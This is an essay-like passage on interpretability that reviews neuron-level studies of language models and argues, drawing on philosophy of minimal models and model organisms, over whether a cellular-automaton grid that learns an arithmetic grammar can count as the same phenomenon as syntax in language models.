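A description of a neuron is more convincing if it predicts the neuron's behavior. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to that essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents describe each neuron they studied in another Qwen model. Given only the description, a second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text rarely has much to do with a neuron's subject, such as Colorado. In a harder test, the second model had to simulate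 a neuron's strong responses token by token. Putting the simulated values back into the network repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic looked at both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's state. They describe a neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that responds to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about a Gospel. The neuron's output connects these otherwise unrelated questions, because in both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

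In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have a single job, because a neuron could add different things on different occasions. Facts were spread over many neurons, and making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them. But those neurons mostly represented related concepts, so a person could still follow how the model recalled the fact.

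The number of neurons remains a problem. Tigges and colleagues silenced the weakest 92.2% of the neuron responses they studied on each pass, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. That increase is modest, but larger than the change in loss on web text that Lee and colleagues reported from training on NCA grids first.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and the largest model, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even with a perfect ten-word label for each, the list for one token would be nearly three million words long.

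Such a list would resemble the 128-entry table of the evolved majority rule more than the account of its particles. Someone still has to find which groups of neurons matter together and describe what they do in fewer words. In March 2025, Anthropic's method captured only a fraction of Claude's computation, and people needed a few hours to understand its results for a prompt of a few dozen words. AI agents have since taken over some of that work, as in the Goodfire study.

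*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding as knowing a network's mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Nobody can predict a whole language model's behaviour this way, but other practical goals are more achievable. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped Shone and Dunlap show that most of the tested methods for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appear to hide it instead.

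Lack of access also limits what researchers can observe. In another LessWrong post, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that outsiders can't tell whether the Goodfire techniques work on companies' unpublished architectures, but expects that at least some do. Anthropic can fully observe a model like Claude, while everyone else can see almost nothing inside it. Anyone can train and record an NCA.

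Anthropic's interpretability team used to have the long-term aim of fully decomposing models into understandable parts, but now concentrates on work likely to help safety within about 18 months, according to Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update*. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a method for such cases that reads out the concepts a model is ready to put into words, even if they never appear in its answer. They report that these concepts accompany a much larger amount of automatic processing.

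## Arguments for and against calling it the same phenomenon

Language models write grammatical text, yet researchers who look inside them don't find explicit grammar rules or parse trees in the weights. Wei takes this as proof that a system can handle grammar without them, but considers language models too large for researchers to see how. Wei therefore studied a grid small enough to observe completely, and calls it "an independent instance of the same phenomenon" rather than a model of it.

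That phrase could mean several things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What it says | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | A small local rule can do the task, so attention and billions of weights aren't necessary for it | One grid that does the task without shortcuts |
| Analogy | The grid and language models are alike in some respects | A list of those respects |
| Same behaviour | They succeed and fail on the same inputs | Tests of both on the same inputs, with matching errors |
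| Same algorithm | They go through corresponding intermediate steps | A mapping between their internal states, and interventions with matching effects |
| Usable model | Findings about the grid are a reliable guide to language models | Findings from the grid that later hold up in language models |

One of these claims can be true when another is false. For example, Wei's addition network and Claude 3.5 Haiku can both work out that 36 + 59 = 95, but they use different algorithms. The network passes a carry from one column to the next, while Haiku combines a rough estimate with the last digit. The order of the table isn't strict either, since one system can help predict another without sharing its algorithm.

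### Shared training and repeated updates

Both systems learn by gradient descent, refine their internal numbers through a series of updates, and develop internal organisation that nobody specified. These similarities are easy to confirm, but they hold for nearly any deep network, including image classifiers, so they support little more than an analogy.

Benedikt Hartl, who also led the study that stretched pictures of fish, makes a more ambitious version of the argument with Pio-Lopez and colleagues in *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization* (2026). They treat transformers, NCAs and diffusion models as examples of one process. (Diffusion models, which many image generators use, start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step.) All three represent data as lists of numbers, which one can picture as positions in a space. In this account, a system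 "remaps" the space when it updates its representation to fit new information, and "navigates" it when it moves step by step towards a target. They apply the same description to salamanders that regrow limbs and flatworms that adapt to a poison.

The most specific link they cite is a proof that attention is mathematically equivalent to an update in a kind of Hopfield network. A Hopfield network stores patterns as attractors and moves a noisy input towards the nearest one. In the version that matches attention, the new state is a weighted mixture of the stored patterns:

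new state = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + …, where pᵢ is proportional to e^(β × xᵢ·s)

Here s is the current state, xᵢ is a stored pattern, xᵢ·s measures how well the two match, and β sets how strongly the best match dominates. With stored patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1), a starting state of (0.6, 0.4) and β = 10, one update gives (0.88, 0.12) and a second gives (0.9995, 0.0005), which is almost exactly the first pattern.

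However, a transformer layer takes only one such step. The next layer has different weights, so in effect it stores different patterns. An NCA applies the same rule many times, which is why it can settle into an attractor. Hartl and colleagues acknowledge that transformers are strictly feedforward, meaning data pass through the layers in one direction. They also note that NCAs and diffusion models are trained differently.

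"Error minimisation" also describes some of these systems more literally than others. A diffusion model estimates the noise at every step. In a transformer or an NCA, the loss measures the error only during training.

The larger problem is that the description fits too many systems. A thermostat that learns how quickly a house cools also updates an internal model and moves towards a target. Hartl and colleagues might accept this, since they want a framework that includes simple non-living systems. But if the framework covers both a thermostat and a transformer, we can't use it to decide whether a finding about a grid will hold in a language model.

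### What a small case can rule out

Wei's grid works as an existence proof whether or not it resembles other networks. It is a counterexample to the claim that a network must have attention to judge flat expressions of 1,000 tokens.

*Minimal model explanations of cognition* (Brancazio and Meyer, 2023) discusses a similar case from chemistry. Some oil droplets propel themselves along chemical gradients, as bacteria do when they look for food. A bacterium has about 8,000 receptors and a signalling system that compares present and past concentrations, while a droplet has only a few chemical ingredients. Brancazio and Meyer think such droplets are useful, whether or not they count as cognitive, because they expose wrong assumptions about what a behaviour requires.

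The droplets show that following a gradient isn't enough to prove that bacteria have a memory, but they don't rule one out. Likewise, we can't determine from the grid whether language models rely on attention to process grammar.

*Inspirational anchors*, an article on minimal computational models in cognitive science, discusses the worry that such models establish only logical possibilities. For NCAs, the possibility was already established. Some cellular automata are universal, so a local rule that recognises the full arithmetic grammar must exist, and Wei calls the question of what they can express trivial. The new result is that gradient descent can use one-bit labels to find a rule that works for part of this task. This is worth knowing, although the strings that the rule handles reliably are mostly flat.

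### Explanations that leave out the details

A small system can sometimes explain a large one even though it gets most of the details wrong. Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, argue that it can do so when we can explain why those details don't matter.

Their main example happens to be a cellular automaton. In a lattice gas, particles move between the points of a hexagonal grid and collide according to simple rules. Real molecules do nothing of the sort. Yet if we average over many points, the flow through a pipe has the same profile as in a real fluid:

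v = v_max × (1 − r²/R²)

Here v is the speed at distance r from the centre of a pipe with radius R. Halfway to the wall, the fluid moves at 75% of its top speed.

Physicists explain the match by renormalisation. They replace each small block of the system with an average, rescale the result and repeat, removing more detail each time. Systems that end up with the same description belong to the same universality class. As a rough analogy, the totals of many coin tosses and of many die rolls, once shifted and rescaled, follow the same bell curve, although a coin has two outcomes and a die has six. For fluids, the features that matter are locality, conservation and symmetry.

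Belonging to a universality class can have precise consequences. According to *There's Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2023), a physicist's essay on renormalisation, it is why minimal models describe with quantitative accuracy how smooth flow becomes turbulent.

The explanation doesn't always need renormalisation. *Market Crashes as Critical Phenomena?* (2017), which applies the account to a model of financial crashes, notes that Batterman and Rice also count as an example Ronald Fisher's explanation of why many species have about as many males as females. If males become rare, each male has more offspring on average, so parents who produce more sons have more grandchildren and the shortage shrinks. The argument works for both seals and beetles because it hardly depends on anything else about them.

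There is no such argument for the grammar experiments. It would require showing that networks trained on strings from a grammar develop the same organisation whether they use attention or local updates. Wei seems to want something like this, comparing Proto-CKY to a crystal rather than a clock and suggesting that we ask what conditions make this kind of order inevitable. But when Wei trained a transformer on the same task, its attention maps looked nothing like a chart, which is some evidence that the architecture is one of the details that matter.

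Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, objects that if a simple model can explain a real system because both belong to the same class, the real system should explain the model equally well. Lange also suspects that class membership is only another common feature, and Batterman and Rice had said that common features were not the source of the explanation. *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, a defence of their account, replies that the goal is to explain a pattern across many different systems rather than the behaviour of one. It adds that without that explanation, a match could be just "a helpful coincidence of mathematical detail".

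I think the reply works for fluids, where the pattern covers a huge range of substances. It gives little support to the comparison between the grid and the small transformer, because those are only two systems and nobody has derived their similar failures from anything more general.

The account also makes Wei's wording a stronger claim than it seems. Brancazio and Meyer discuss a dilemma from the philosopher Patrick McGivern. On Batterman and Rice's view, a minimal model is useful because it belongs to the same class as its target, so a useful minimal model of cognition must itself be an instance of cognition. If this is right, calling the grid an instance already makes the claim that would justify using it as a model. Brancazio and Meyer avoid the dilemma by denying that cognition forms a universality class. Wei could say the same about syntax, but would then need another reason to put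 the grid and language models in one category.

### Wei's definition of emergence

The most serious objection comes from Wei's own definitions. For syntax to count as emergent, Wei first requires that the state at any position depend only on a neighbourhood of fixed size. Attention breaks that constraint, as Wei acknowledges by grouping it with CKY among methods that rely on "some form of global coordination". Wei also requires a single rule that runs until the system settles, whereas an ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers with different weights. This is why Wei's appendix calls the grid's pattern emergent and the transformer's learned.

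If the phenomenon is the emergence of syntax in Wei's sense, large language models are not instances of it, because they are transformers, and so the grid can't be *another* instance alongside them.

One way to repair the definition is to drop emergence and use Wei's criteria for syntactic processing, which do not include locality. Language models would then arguably qualify. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a syntactic structure that no sentence in its training data shared, and that language models generally follow the rules of syntax when they produce new text. Probes have also found phrase structure inside such models. Under this definition, it is doubtful whether the grid qualifies, because a machine with fixed memory could do everything Wei has shown the grid doing.

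This repair also has a drawback, because "same phenomenon" would no longer imply anything about how the processing happens. Wei turned to the grid because language models don't show how their processing happens.

Wei could instead loosen the definition of emergence to allow attention. But any definition loose enough to include a transformer would probably include most deep networks too.

Wei's discussion section suggests another reading of "same phenomenon". It distinguishes syntax as a mathematical object, which is exact and unlimited, from syntax as a physical process, which has limited capacity and makes characteristic mistakes. People who know a language have the physical kind, and so do the grid and, presumably, language models. This is the most attractive reading, but it doesn't imply that all three work alike. A pocket calculator is also a limited physical version of arithmetic, since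 it rounds its answers and runs out of digits, but studying one wouldn't show us how people add.

Wei's conclusion leaves the question open, and the introduction should have done so too.

### What the grid leaves out

Every legal expression in Wei's arithmetic grammar has exactly one parse tree, whereas English sentences often have several. In "I saw the man with the telescope", either person could have the telescope, and a reader has to use the context to decide. Choosing between parses by meaning is a large part of understanding language. The grid's five tokens have no meanings and its expressions are never ambiguous, so studying it can't show how a language model makes this choice.

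The same is true of abilities that depend on broad training. Language models can pick up a new task from a few examples in their input. This ability wouldn't help an NCA trained on one grammar, so we can't expect to find it there.

It is also unclear how much the cells achieve together that they couldn't achieve separately. Ferreira (2026), in *Cognitive Cells*, points out that a cell in the Game of Life has no competence of its own, so anything a pattern computes is trivially emergent. Ferreira's "cells" are small language models with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters, which can solve problems alone. A group of them may do well just because its members do, so Ferreira compares groups that communicate with groups that only vote. Debate and other popular ways of interacting did not beat voting when both used the same amount of computation, but communication helped when the evidence was too large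 for any one cell's memory.

Wei's cells are less simple than those in the Game of Life. Each receives two tokens directly, and a single cell can detect most of the errors in the test strings. The grid may therefore differ less from language models, whose individual neurons and attention heads already do recognisable jobs, than the Game of Life analogy suggests. A comparison like Ferreira's would have each cell check its own pair without any communication, and reject the string if any cell finds an error. If this scored nearly as well as the full grid, the cells' interaction would add very little.

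### Marr's levels of analysis

A defender of Wei can reply that two systems may be the same at one level and different at another. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels: the computational level is what problem a system solves, the algorithmic level is how it solves it, and the implementation level is what physically carries out the steps. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with birds, which must all obey the same aerodynamics, though some flap and others soar.

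Griffiths and colleagues use these levels to reconcile the two sides of an old argument about whether minds use symbols. They hold that grammars and logic describe the problem, while neural networks show how a mind or machine approximates the solution. On this view, the grid and a language model could solve the same problem with different algorithms, so the evidence that their mechanisms differ would not count against calling the phenomenon the same in both.

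Some support for this comes from neuroscience. *Minimal models and canonical neural computations* (Chirimuuta, 2014) argues that the mechanisms behind certain standard computations in the brain explain little about them, and that a better explanation shows why these computations are an efficient way to encode information.

But the grid has to classify a string as legal or illegal, whereas a language model has to predict the next token, which also depends on which legal strings are common. Ku and colleagues describe how this affected GPT-4, a model from 2023. It counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. It decoded 51% of messages in a simple cipher when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely series of words. Wei's yes-or-no target doesn't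 similarly reward favouring common answers.

We also can't tell from Marr's levels when two systems share an algorithm. Griffiths and colleagues say researchers still need a better theory of when one system counts as implementing another.

### Samples and stand-ins

Biologists have a similar problem when they study flies to learn about people. Levy and Currie (2015), in *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models*, argue that a fruit fly is a sample from a wider class, while a theoretical model is a stand-in built to resemble its target in chosen respects.

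Their example of a theoretical model is Vito Volterra's account of fish in the Adriatic. Fishing nearly stopped there during the First World War, and predators became a larger share of the fish. Volterra wrote two equations, with V for the number of prey and P for the number of predators:

- change in V = rV − aVP
- change in P = abVP − mP

Prey multiply at rate r, predators die at rate m, a is how efficiently predators catch prey, and b is how many new predators each catch supports. The populations are in balance when the number of predators is P = r/a and the number of prey is V = m/(ab). If boats catch a fraction f of both kinds, r falls by f and m rises by f, so the balance becomes P = (r − f)/a and V = (m + f)/(ab). Fishing therefore leaves fewer predators and more prey, and stopping it does the reverse, as in the Adriatic.

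Volterra knew that his model's result came from prey feeding predators and predators reducing prey, so he could check whether real fish interact that way. Nobody can yet name the feature of Wei's grid that produces Proto-CKY, so it is hard to check whether other systems share it.

Wei's description of the grid as an instance sounds more like Levy and Currie's idea of a sample, so we need some reason to think the grid is representative. Biologists can check other species directly, although they then use the first organism only to learn what to look for. They can also rely on circumstantial evidence. For example, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out how nerve signals travel in the giant axon of a squid. Researchers already knew that sodium and potassium affected the nerves and muscles of many other animals in similar ways, which suggested that the basic mechanism was the same.

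The other route is shared ancestry. Flies and people inherited many of the same genes, so a basic mechanism found in one probably exists in the other. Levy and Currie regard this kind of inference as special to biology.

Small transformers share their design with large ones. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition (clock arithmetic) with an unexpected Fourier method. In 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that language models with billions of parameters also add by combining angles. The small model was a good guide to the large ones here, even though its method was unlike the one people use. An NCA is less like a large transformer, since it usually lacks attention and learns a different kind of task.

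Circumstantial evidence is therefore the better option for NCAs. Researchers could train several kinds of network on the same strings, including recurrent networks, convolutional networks and transformers of different sizes. A result that held in all of them would be more likely to hold in large language models than one found only in an NCA.

A common objection is that researchers chose tasks and layouts that suit a grid. This doesn't in itself disqualify the work, since biologists chose the squid partly because its axon is so large, but it can bias the results. Levy and Currie cite a criticism that organisms picked for the laboratory tend not to have complex life cycles, so biology may neglect such cycles. Studying an unambiguous grammar laid out in a square table could mislead researchers in the same way.

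Not everyone accepts the view of organisms as samples. In *Model Organisms as Scientific Representations*, Lorenzo Sartori argues that an inference from one organism to another needs a mapping that translates properties of the first into properties of the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), Sartori holds that researchers must justify such a mapping case by case. The entry also describes a compromise by Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda, who see the organism as the carrier of a model and the model itself as the parts that researchers pick out and interpret.

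The obvious candidate for that mapping pairs Wei's grid with a transformer's attention scores, since both are tables with an entry for each pair of tokens, but the two tables work differently. Cells in the grid update by reading neighbouring cells, while an attention score comes from the vectors of its own two tokens, and neighbouring scores don't exchange anything. A better mapping may exist, but someone has to propose it before anyone can test whether the two systems share an algorithm.

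### A prediction that could fail

Most of these disagreements point to the same test. Researchers should derive a prediction from the grid that they wouldn't already expect, then check it in a language model. How much a success counts depends on how likely it was anyway:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the systems are alike ÷ chance of the result if they aren't)

Suppose a result has a 90% chance of appearing if the grid and language models are alike in the relevant way. If it has an 80% chance when they aren't, finding it multiplies the odds that they are alike by only about 1.1. If that chance is 10%, finding it multiplies the odds by nine. Confirming a prediction such as "internal structure will appear during training" is weak evidence, because the result is likely whether or not they are alike.

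The experiments on common and uncommon answers are a good example of how this can work. McCoy and colleagues predicted from the training objective that language models would do worse when the right answer is improbable text, even on tasks where probability should make no difference, and then confirmed this in several models. The logic is the same, although they started from the objective rather than a small system.

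Wei's experiments did not test whether a finding about a trained grid also holds in a large language model. The best candidate for such a test is the trade-off between handling long strings and handling nested ones, which Wei checked only in a small transformer. Other experiments trained language models on NCA output, but they tested only how useful that output is as training data.

The trade-off would be fairly easy to test by training three copies of an open language model to judge arithmetic expressions. The first copy would train only on short flat strings. For the second, nested strings would make up 30% of the examples, and for the third, that 30% would come from an unrelated task. The test would then compare their accuracy on long flat strings. The third copy is needed because training a network on one task often makes it worse at another, so a drop in accuracy after nested training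 would not be surprising by itself. The prediction succeeds only if the nested strings reduce accuracy more than the unrelated examples do.

Even a success would be only limited evidence of the grid's value, because the small transformer predicts the trade-off just as well. It would support the claim that the systems share a behaviour, but would not show whether they use the same algorithm.

A prediction based on locality would be more revealing. The grid takes more steps to settle on longer strings because information has to cross more cells. If language models processed grammar in a similar way, a verb's link to its subject should appear in later layers when more words separate them, even if the nesting stays the same. Researchers could compare "The keys on the table are" with "The keys on the small old wooden table are", using a probe with a control task to find the layer where the link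 becomes readable. Attention can connect the two words in a single layer at either distance, so without a shared algorithm there is little reason to expect a steady delay. I doubt they would find one. If they did, across many sentences and several models, it would be much better evidence for a shared algorithm than anything from the grid so far.
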